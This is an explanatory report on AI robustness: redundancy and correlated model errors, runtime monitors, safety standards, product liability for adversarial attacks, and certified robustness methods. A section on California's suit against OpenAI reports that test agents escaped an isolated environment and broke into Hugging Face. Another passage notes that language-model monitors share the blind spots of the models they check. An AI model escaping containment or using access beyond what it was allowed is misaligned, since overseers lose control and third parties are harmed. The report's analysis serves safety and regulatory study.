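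Littlewood likewise concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only fairly modest claims about software reliability can be scientifically justified. Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can produce meaningful reliability figures in some cases, but not all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require such figures, and a company that only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

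Aviation authorities therefore judge complex software largely by how a company develops it. Where exhaustive testing is impossible, the FAA accepts "development assurance", in which developers write down the requirements, check that they are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The more harm a malfunction could do, the more rigorous this work has to be. IEC 61508 similarly sets numerical limits for random hardware failures but prescribes working methods to prevent design mistakes.

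This approach is hard to apply to a learned model because developers never write down its most important requirements. For example, nobody specifies what pneumonia looks like, so a reviewer cannot trace the parameters of a classifier that detects it back to a specification. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how safety work on such components has shifted from the program to the data and development tools. ISO/PAS 8800, the vehicle industry's guidance on AI, assumes that somebody has already derived a maximum error rate for the AI component from the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle. The paper argues that nobody has derived this rate for cars that drive themselves but can hand control back to the driver.

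### The arithmetic of redundancy

Two unreliable parts can make a reliable system if they fail at different times. Suppose a hospital runs two pneumonia classifiers on every X-ray and sends the image to a radiologist whenever they disagree. Each classifier is wrong on 1% of images. An error goes unnoticed only if both are wrong:

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong)

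If the two classifiers' errors are independent, the rate of unnoticed errors is 1% × 1% = 0.01%, or one image in 10,000. If 60% of the images that fool one classifier also fool the other, the rate is 1% × 60% = 0.6%, or 60 images in 10,000. The second classifier then reduces unnoticed errors by a factor of 1.7 instead of 100.

Safety rules require the manufacturer to prove that failures are independent. The FAA counts any group of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes a similar principle in ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Manufacturers may meet a demanding safety level with two independent components that each meet a less demanding one, and earlier work has shown how a vehicle could verify their independence while running.

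For very reliable systems, testing cannot prove that redundant program versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers would probably see no joint failure in 100 years of running them. If they then assumed independence, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

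Learned models have the advantage of failing often enough to measure. On 10,000 labelled X-rays, two classifiers with 1% error rates should fail together about once if their errors are independent, and about 60 times if 60% of their errors overlap. A rule could require the provider to report this joint failure rate. For products that detect several objects in one picture, *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes measures that work object by object, because two detectors may miss different pedestrians in the same scene. However, a measured joint failure rate holds only for conditions like those in the test, and a new scanner might cause both classifiers to fail at once.

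### Evidence that models fail together

The classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently used conventional software. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program without discussing it with one another. They ran each version on a million test cases, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same case about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. Version 8 failed on 323 cases. Version 20, written at the other university, failed on all of them, although it failed on only 0.09% of cases overall.

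The shared mistakes that Knight and Leveson examined came from hard parts of the problem rather than unclear instructions. For instance, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle one is 180 degrees, not only when an angle is zero. Knight and Leveson concluded that backups may achieve less than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), a later study by Hatton showed that using several versions can usefully improve reliability even if they are not independent.

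AI-written programs show the same pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises an experiment in which coding agents wrote 48 versions of Knight and Leveson's program, and many again failed together. It also cites a study of 224 programming problems and 12 models, in which a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) calls the fraction of this expected improvement that is achieved "redundancy effectiveness". This measure could be useful to regulators because it separates the benefit of redundancy from the quality of the individual programs.

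Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The 60% in the X-ray example is a different quantity, the chance that the second model is wrong when the first is. On multiple-choice questions, a system that compares two models' answers misses an error only when both choose the same wrong answer, so its rate of unnoticed errors depends on both quantities. If the first model were wrong 1% of the time and both quantities were 60%, that rate would be 1% × 60% × 60% = 0.36%.

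More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so shared errors may become more common as models improve. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that models also share errors in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

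Taking a vote among many models may therefore achieve little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The paper attributes this to shared errors, and models that failed on a question did pick the same wrong option 87% of the time. But weak models also lower the accuracy of a vote, so the comparison with the best model is a little unfair. The paper also notes that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of questions with four options.

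For image classifiers, the closest evidence is the transfer of adversarial examples from one model to another, which caused error rates of up to 43% in the 2013 handwriting experiments. If an attacker can reliably fool the first model, the 1% error rate in the redundancy formula no longer matters, and the chance that both models fail is the transfer rate. A backup with a 43% transfer rate would stop 57% of such attacks, which is useful but far from a hundredfold improvement.

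A regulator can define a transfer test in different ways. The benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) alters 1,000 images to fool one network, with changes of up to 16 steps out of 255, and records how often other networks misread them. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) counts only images that both models read correctly before the attack and whose altered versions fooled the first model. The narrower count is better for judging a backup model because it does not depend on the models' ordinary accuracy or on how often the attack works on its original target. Results also depend on which model is used to generate the attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which draws on 36 network designs, reports that attacks generated using networks trained to resist attacks are more effective against other networks.

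A different source of information is likely to be a better backup than a second model that reads the same image. A map, for instance, would still show a stop sign that stickers had disguised. The FAA's examples of common causes include the failure of a sensor that supplies several systems, and an altered image that reaches two classifiers creates much the same problem.

### Fallbacks and runtime monitors

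Detecting a failure helps only if the system can then do something safe. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg. If their results differed, the signals turned red. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement between two programs disconnected the automatic control of the wing flaps and slats, and the crew had backup procedures for landing. A train can stop and a hospital can leave an X-ray for a radiologist, but a car in the fast lane cannot immediately reach a safe state.

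Many AI products use a person as the fallback. The FAA allows aircraft manufacturers to rely on the crew in this way, but they must verify that the warning appears and that pilots will recognise it and can respond in time. The FAA does not consider numerical estimates of crew error feasible, so it does not accept the kind of claim an AI provider makes by saying that human review will catch, say, 95% of mistakes.

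A runtime monitor checks a system while it is running and triggers a fallback when something looks wrong. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes one for AI components in vehicles, where a model may give a wrong answer without an error signal. The safety argument then depends on the monitor, which engineers can verify, rather than on the model. This works only if the monitor catches enough of the model's errors without raising too many false alarms.

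Suppose a model misclassifies 100 of 10,000 X-rays. A monitor catches 90 of these errors but also flags 5% of the 9,900 correct answers. This reduces undetected errors from 100 to 10, but radiologists have to review 585 images, of which 495 (85%) are false alarms. A rule for monitors therefore needs to limit both missed errors and false alarms.

Such a rule must also specify what the monitor has to detect. Many monitors look for unfamiliar inputs, and some are much easier to detect than others. For a system that reads X-rays, a photograph of a cat is easier to detect than an X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner, so a provider could report an excellent detection rate by testing only with images that are obviously not X-rays. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also different from detecting errors, because models make mistakes on ordinary images, and a monitor, like a person, can fail to distinguish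 an adversarial example from an ordinary image.

If the monitor is itself a learned model, it may share the weaknesses of the model it checks. Kim and colleagues tested this by using language models to grade other models' answers. The graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer. The effect was especially strong when the grader and the graded model came from the same company.

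Monitors can also fail without anyone noticing. For hidden failures that could contribute to an accident, the FAA accepts a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate multiplied by the time the failure could go undetected. A monitor that breaks down once every 10,000 hours would need to be checked at least every 10 hours. Regulators could apply the same formula to an AI system's monitor if someone can estimate how often it breaks down.

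### Functional-safety standards for AI

Standards bodies are adapting these methods to AI. BSI, the British standards body, says in its proposal for a new document that existing general standards on functional safety do not fully cover AI, which makes it hard for industries to adopt the technology. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) is a technical report, so it describes risks and available methods but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will include them.

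According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will cover AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI tools that help design safety functions. Manufacturers will have to use it together with existing functional-safety standards. Guarding an AI system with conventional safety functions matches the approach of putting a verifiable monitor around a model that nobody can fully verify.

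In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed the whole series as under development. On 11 April, ISO/IEC had closed the comment period on a draft of Part 3, which contains examples. Even once finished, the series would not automatically be a harmonised standard under EU law.

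## Foreseeability, defect and reasonable care in law

Courts have long decided how much a product must withstand, and they do so without a numerical definition of robustness. They ask what a maker could have foreseen, what a careful maker would have done about it, and how much safety the public could expect. These questions work fairly well when inputs change because of a new scanner or a noisy sensor, but they are harder to answer when someone has altered an input on purpose.

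### Foreseeable use, misuse and attack

Makers generally have to allow for predictable mistakes as well as correct use. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats misuse as foreseeable if it is not unreasonable in the circumstances. Its examples are a machine operator losing concentration and the behaviour of children. A radiographer who picks the wrong exposure setting would probably fall under the same rule, so the X-ray classifier would have to handle the resulting image.

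This rule is hard to apply to attacks. The Directive's recitals (explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles) limit foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign to fool cars is not acting lawfully, but the driver who then passes the sign is using the car as its maker intended.

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Courts usually ask whether a person could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. Researchers showed in 2018 that stickers on a stop sign could make an image classifier misread it, so a carmaker could hardly argue today that nobody expected such an attack.

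Foreseeing a crime does not automatically make a company liable for it. English law imposes no general duty to stop strangers from doing deliberate harm. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings, but the House of Lords held that the cinema's owner was not liable. In the United States, the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of case law, makes an exception where the likelihood of someone's wrongdoing is what made the conduct careless. For example, a company that sells weak locks cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar. The same reasoning should apply to a face-recognition gate, because its purpose is to keep out impostors. It applies less clearly to a classifier that sorts a hospital's archive.

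A maker can also foresee an attack and still have done enough to guard against it. In 1988 a federal court in New York rejected a claim against the makers of the painkiller Tylenol after a stranger put cyanide in a bottle of capsules. Earlier poisonings had made the danger obvious, but the package had several tamper-resistant features, and the law did not require it to be tamper-proof.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

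The best-known statement of how much care is enough comes from an American case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank with nobody on board. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

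Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the right-hand side should be the expected loss that the precaution would avoid. Suppose a carmaker sells 200,000 cars that read stop signs with a camera. Over its lifetime, each car has a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring someone because a person has tampered with a sign, and the average injury costs €500,000. The carmaker can then expect two injuries and a loss of €1 million. Its engineers propose two precautions, with these illustrative figures:

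| Precaution | Cost | Injuries avoided | Loss avoided | Cost ÷ loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model on adversarial examples | €400,000 | 1.2 | €600,000 | 0.67 |
| Also checking each sign against a map | €900,000 more | 0.4 more | €200,000 more | 4.5 |

Under the Hand formula, the carmaker has to retrain the model but doesn't have to add the map. The conclusion about retraining could easily change, because models trained to resist attacks often become worse at reading ordinary inputs. If the retrained model caused an extra 0.5 injuries by misreading unaltered signs, it would avoid only 0.7 injuries overall. Avoiding those injuries is worth €350,000, which is less than the cost of retraining.

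The probability of an attack is the hardest number to estimate. Engineers can learn from repair records how often lenses get scratched, but the number of attacks depends on people's decisions. If instructions for altering signs spread online and attacks became ten times as common, the map would avoid €2 million of losses for €900,000. Leaving it out would then be careless, even though the car was the same. The formula can therefore be used to assess robustness in terms of cost, but it cannot give manufacturers a fixed target.

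### Reasonably practicable precautions

British safety law often requires an employer to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In the leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a miner died when the side of an underground road collapsed at a point with no supports. The Court of Appeal held that the Board could escape liability only by proving that the cost of making the road safe was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

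This is stricter than the Hand formula because a precaution may be compulsory even if it costs somewhat more than the harm it would prevent, and because the company has to prove that the precaution was not worth taking. In the example, the map costs 4.5 times the loss it would avoid. It is unclear whether that is grossly disproportionate, because the courts have set no fixed ratio. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the British safety regulator suggested ratios between 2 and 10, depending on who was at risk and how severely.

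The same idea may help to interpret the AI Act. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann interprets the Act as requiring providers of high-risk systems to keep reducing risk until further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits. The residual risk must be acceptable, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for this.

In principle, this kind of duty applies equally to attacks and accidents, since a deliberate collapse injures a miner as badly as an accidental one. In practice, the company would have to show that it had looked at possible attacks and the cost of defending against them, and a memo stating that attacks are unlikely would not be enough.

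### Two tests for a defective design

A claimant in product liability must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm but, unlike in negligence, does not have to prove that anyone was careless. American courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective.

Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test could be very demanding in the stop sign example, because any driver can read a sign with a few stickers on it, and buyers may well expect the car to read it too. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court confined the test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. The test would probably not cover subtle attacks, because ordinary consumers don't know how a classifier responds to changes in individual pixels.

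Under the risk-utility test, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks. Here a claimant could point to models trained on adversarial examples, which withstand attacks much better than ordinary ones. If the car has stored the image, an expert can also run it through the alternative model to see whether that model reads the sign correctly, which repeats the accident more exactly than is possible with most other products.

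This demonstration can mislead, however, because the attacker designed the stickers to fool the original model. An alternative model may read them correctly only because nobody has attacked it yet. A determined attacker would have designed different stickers for a car that used the alternative. A fairer test would be to design new attacks against each model, with equal effort.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

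The new Directive (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law and covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. The old law continues to cover earlier products. The original text applied to products marketed "after" 9 December, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports a correction to "after" 8 December. Member states have to put the rules into national law by 9 December, but with less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December.

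The Directive now treats software as a product, whether it comes on a device or runs in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test is objective, so a court considers what people may reasonably expect rather than what a particular buyer believed. A warning does not make a defective product safe, so a carmaker could not avoid liability by writing in the manual that stickers may confuse the camera.

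When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must take account of safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements, and a vulnerability can by itself make a product defective. The manufacturer of a defective product remains just as liable if a third party exploits the weakness. The Directive is therefore clearer than negligence law about intervening wrongdoers. It leaves open how much resistance to attack the public may expect, and a manufacturer can still argue that a vulnerability shared by every comparable product is not a defect. The victim's own conduct, such as carelessly failing to install a security update, can also reduce the compensation.

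Manufacturers remain responsible for software they control after sale. A manufacturer that can still supply updates but fails to supply a necessary fix cannot escape liability by showing that the vulnerability became dangerous only after the sale. Releasing an improved model does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so companies have one less reason to hold back improvements.

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. For a patient harmed by a classifier with millions of parameters, this could be impossible, so the Directive allows courts to presume some of it:

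| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | The defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | The defect |
| The product is defective, and this kind of damage is typical of the defect | The causal link |
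| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. The last is the most important for machine learning. Claimants can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how an AI system works, but they must still show that a defect is likely. The second may also help claimants after an attack, because nobody can check whether an image was tampered with unless it was stored. If a product cannot keep logs that the law requires, the court presumes a defect.

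### The state-of-the-art defence

A manufacturer is not liable under the Directive if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company's own engineers knew. This standard applies for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, so a company that can still update a model has to keep up with research on new attacks.

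This defence gives little protection against claims about adversarial examples, which have been publicly known since 2013, because it depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether anyone could have repaired it. A manufacturer might reply that it knew attacks were possible but could not have discovered a particular attack. Whether this works depends on what the court regards as the defect. Tests with known methods would have revealed the model's general sensitivity to small changes, but the defence has a better chance if the defect is a weakness to a wholly new method.

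National laws on this defence will differ because the Directive lets member states restrict it. Finland excludes it, according to Reed Smith, and Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products. American lawyers also use "state of the art" for a different question, whether a safer design was feasible when the company made the product. That version of the defence would help a maker of image classifiers more, since no known training method stops all attacks.

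### California's suit against OpenAI

A current case in California may test how courts apply foreseeability to AI. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

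The state relies partly on what OpenAI already knew. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes, and that he notes OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint also states that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Only the incidents before the July attack can help show that OpenAI should have expected it.

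OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented" when disclosing it. In response to the suit, a spokesperson objected that the state appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He added that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

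An event can be unprecedented and still foreseeable, because courts consider whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. The point about other labs could even help the state, because OpenAI could have expected a problem that the whole industry had identified. Following common practice does not excuse a company either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for sailing without working radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs carried radios.

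The case will not settle the law on adversarial examples, because nobody altered the agents' inputs to make them attack, and the state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that harms a community), not for negligence or a defective product. Still, the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, which is close to the weighing in the Hand formula. The state wants court orders, civil penalties and the surrender of profits. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

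### Liability or technical rules

A legislature could leave robustness to the courts instead of writing technical requirements. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do. Liability also saves administrative costs, because courts act only after harm occurs. Rules set in advance work better when companies could not pay for the harm they cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue.

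Liability has an advantage for machine learning because developers know their models better than any authority, and attacks change faster than legislators can revise a numerical limit. A court can judge the whole system, including any radiologist or backup, against what people knew at the time. COHUBICOL argues that compensation for victims of unreliable AI gives companies a reason to make it robust, provided that the law is foreseeable. Existing law may also cover more AI harms than critics assume. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) summarises a legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which found that English law can largely deal with these harms without a special AI regime.

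Liability works badly when victims cannot tell that a model has failed. A patient whose cancer a classifier missed may never learn that the software was wrong, let alone that someone had tampered with the image. The EU's Product Liability Directive also covers only some kinds of harm. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and damage to data that they do not use for work at all. Companies cannot claim, and discrimination or purely financial loss does not create liability by itself. An applicant whom a recruitment model wrongly rejects would have to rely on other laws, although the AI Act classes such models as high-risk.

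Uncertainty is a problem for companies too. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* says the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, called for guidance on the new presumptions. Business leaders and lawyers at its March 2026 meeting warned that differing national rules could increase the risk of litigation. Their concern has some basis, since Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden plan to use less demanding wording for when proof is "excessively difficult".

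Politicians disagree about how much liability to add. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, and the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In Britain, the Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes to extend strict liability to software and AI. According to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026), when evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain, the defendant would have to either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or try to disprove it.

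Lawmakers can combine technical rules with liability, and the rules make liability easier to apply. Under the Directive, if a claimant proves that a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement, the court presumes that the product is defective. This presumption helps claimants much more when the requirement sets a limit that an expert can test than when it demands only an "appropriate level" of robustness. But meeting the requirement is a defence only if compliance itself caused the defect, so a manufacturer that passes every prescribed test may still have to pay when an attack that the tests did not cover injures someone.

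## Proof that a bounded change cannot alter the output

Courts can apply a robustness requirement more easily if it describes a property that an expert can check. The most precisely defined property of this kind is local robustness, which means that no change within a stated distance of a given input alters the model's output. Engineers can sometimes prove this mathematically, and the proof covers every attack within that distance, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

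### Definition and distance

For a classifier *f*, an input *x* and a distance ε, local robustness means

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε

The definition of local robustness specifies all four parts of Freiesleben and Grote's schema. The target is the predicted class, the modifier is any alteration of the input, the domain is every input within ε of *x*, and the tolerance is zero. Researchers call a mathematical guarantee of local robustness a certificate.

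The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm, which Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The choice of norm strongly affects which changes a limit allows. In a colour image of 224×224 pixels, an L∞ limit of 8 steps out of 255 lets an attacker change all 150,528 values by 8 steps each. With values scaled from 0 to 1, that change has an L2 size of about 12. An L2 limit of 1 would allow less than one step per value if the change were spread evenly, but it would also allow a single value to go from zero to full brightness. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) equates this limit to changing ten pixels by 80 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8. A law that required robustness "within a distance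 of 1" would have no definite meaning unless it also named the norm and the scale.

The distance ε also has an upper limit. If ε is 0.5 in the L∞ norm, an attacker can turn any image into the same grey square, so a classifier that was robust at this distance for every image would have to give them all the same answer. Even at much smaller distances, the permitted changes may include ones that should alter the answer, such as erasing a faint shadow on a lung.

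A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model confidently misreads an X-ray, a certificate guarantees that it will misread all the near-copies too. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate at distance ε. A classifier that labels every patient healthy would have a certificate for every image, but its certified accuracy would be no higher than the share of healthy patients. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on robust accuracy, because some images without a certificate may still be robust. Accuracy measured under an attack is an upper limit.

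### Margin divided by sensitivity

The simplest certificate needs only two numbers. The margin is how far the model's score is from the threshold. The Lipschitz constant *L* is a bound on the model's sensitivity, meaning that the score never changes by more than *L* times the size of the change to the input. The input therefore has to move at least this far before the answer can change:

guaranteed distance = margin ÷ *L*

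If an X-ray scores 3 points above the threshold and *L* is 10, no change smaller than 0.3 can reverse the answer. For a model with several classes and the L2 norm, Brau and colleagues calculate this limit by dividing the gap between the two highest scores by (√2 × *L*), where *L* now bounds the change in the whole list of scores.

A large margin guarantees little unless *L* is known. Brau and colleagues compared two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a change of size about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. A network designed to have low sensitivity was guaranteed to keep the same output for any change smaller than about 0.24.

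For an ordinary network, engineers can calculate a bound by multiplying the constants of its layers. The result is usually far too large, because it assumes that every layer amplifies the same change as much as it can. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by using layers that rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching them. Each of these layers has a constant of exactly 1, so the product is also 1. Training must also produce large margins, or the certificates will be valid but cover only tiny changes.

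There are several ways to keep the constant at 1, and an inspector should ask which one a provider used. Some developers only add a penalty to the training objective, which brings the constant close to 1 but doesn't guarantee that it equals 1. Others calculate the weights with a formula that always gives permitted values, or use a training procedure that keeps the weights within the permitted set. Once the constant is known, a certificate takes no more computation than running the model once.

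### A worked proof

A network small enough to check by hand shows how the other methods work. Its inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the brightness of two pixels. It has two hidden units, both of a common type called ReLU, which returns a number unchanged if it is positive and returns 0 otherwise:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5)

score = *h*₂ − *h*₁

The network outputs "yes" if the score is above 0. For the input (0.6, 0.4), *h*₁ is 0.2, *h*₂ is 0.5 and the score is 0.3, so the output is "yes". Can changing each pixel by up to 0.1 reverse it?

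If neither pixel changes by more than ε, each hidden unit changes by at most 2ε and the score by at most 4ε. The sensitivity bound therefore guarantees an unchanged output only for changes smaller than 0.3 ÷ 4 = 0.075, so it doesn't settle whether a change of 0.1 can alter the output.

Another approach is interval arithmetic, which calculates the smallest and largest possible value of each quantity in turn:

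| Quantity | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| *x*₂ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| *h*₁ | 0 | 0.4 |
| *h*₂ | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Score | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 | 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 |

The range for the score includes negative numbers, so this calculation also fails to prove that the output cannot change. But no permitted input has a score of −0.1. That score would require *h*₂ to be at its smallest, which needs *x*₁ = 0.5, and *h*₁ to be at its largest at the same time, which needs *x*₁ = 0.7.

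An exact analysis keeps track of this connection. Within the permitted range, *x*₁ is never smaller than *x*₂, and *x*₁ + *x*₂ is always above 0.5. Both units therefore pass their numbers on unchanged:

score = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂ − 0.5

Since *x*₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.5, the score lies between 0.1 and 0.5. It is always positive, so the answer cannot change.

By the same formula, the score first reaches 0 when *x*₂ falls to 0.25. The true limit is therefore a change of 0.15, twice the distance the sensitivity bound guaranteed. If changes of up to 0.2 are permitted, the input (0.6, 0.2) is a counterexample because its score is −0.1, which anyone can confirm by running the network.

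### Incomplete and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. An incomplete verifier, such as interval arithmetic, may fail to prove a property that is true, but any property it does prove holds. A complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample if it has enough time. A regulator should therefore treat "not proved" from an incomplete verifier as an open question rather than evidence of a defect.

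Many complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits a problem into smaller ones until a quick method can solve each of them. In the example, interval arithmetic gives a lowest score of −0.1 over the full range of *x*₁ and 0 over each half. Splitting each half again gives four strips, each with a lowest score of 0.05. The strips cover every permitted input, so these positive scores prove that the answer cannot change.

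A verifier can also split the proof into cases by the state of each hidden unit. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on unchanged or returns 0. Once the verifier has assumed one of these states for every unit, the whole network is a linear formula, which is easy to check. But *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units, which is too many to check one by one.

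*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding exactly whether a bounded change can alter a ReLU network's output is NP-complete. This means that a counterexample is quick to check, but deciding whether one exists is at least as hard as any other problem whose solutions are quick to check. ReLU units can reproduce the steps of a logical formula, so a fast method for verifying every network would also solve every logic puzzle of a notoriously hard type. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

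This result concerns the worst case, and many real networks are easier to verify. Katz and colleagues found that their program could ignore many of the units during its search. But nobody can guarantee that a verifier will finish in time on a particular product, so a law requiring a complete proof for every input might be impossible to meet even for a robust model.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing produces certificates for networks that are too large for complete verification. It turns an existing classifier, known as the base classifier, into a new one that decides by vote:

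1. Choose a noise level σ, the standard deviation of the noise on each value.
2. Make many copies of the image and add fresh random noise to each.
3. Run the base classifier on every copy and answer with the most common class.
4. From the votes, calculate a cautious low estimate *p*_A of the probability of the top class and a cautious high estimate *p*_B for the runner-up.

Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer of the new classifier cannot change within an L2 distance of

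*R* = (σ ÷ 2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve. Suppose σ is 0.5, the top class has a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up has 0.01. These probabilities convert to 2.33 and −2.33, so the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The proof uses the worst case, a base classifier whose top class would lose votes as fast as possible as the image changes. The decision boundary of such a classifier is flat and at right angles to the change. Even then, a change of size 1 would reduce the top class's share only from 99% to about 63%, and the share would fall to 50% only when the change reached 1.16. The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier beyond the top class's starting share, so it applies to a network of any size or design.

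Smoothing uses random noise to provide a guarantee, although tests with random noise failed to reveal the weakness of the early handwriting networks. Unlike those tests, smoothing changes how the classifier decides, and its guarantee covers only changes much smaller than the noise. On a 224×224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical L2 size of 194, about 167 times the guaranteed radius.

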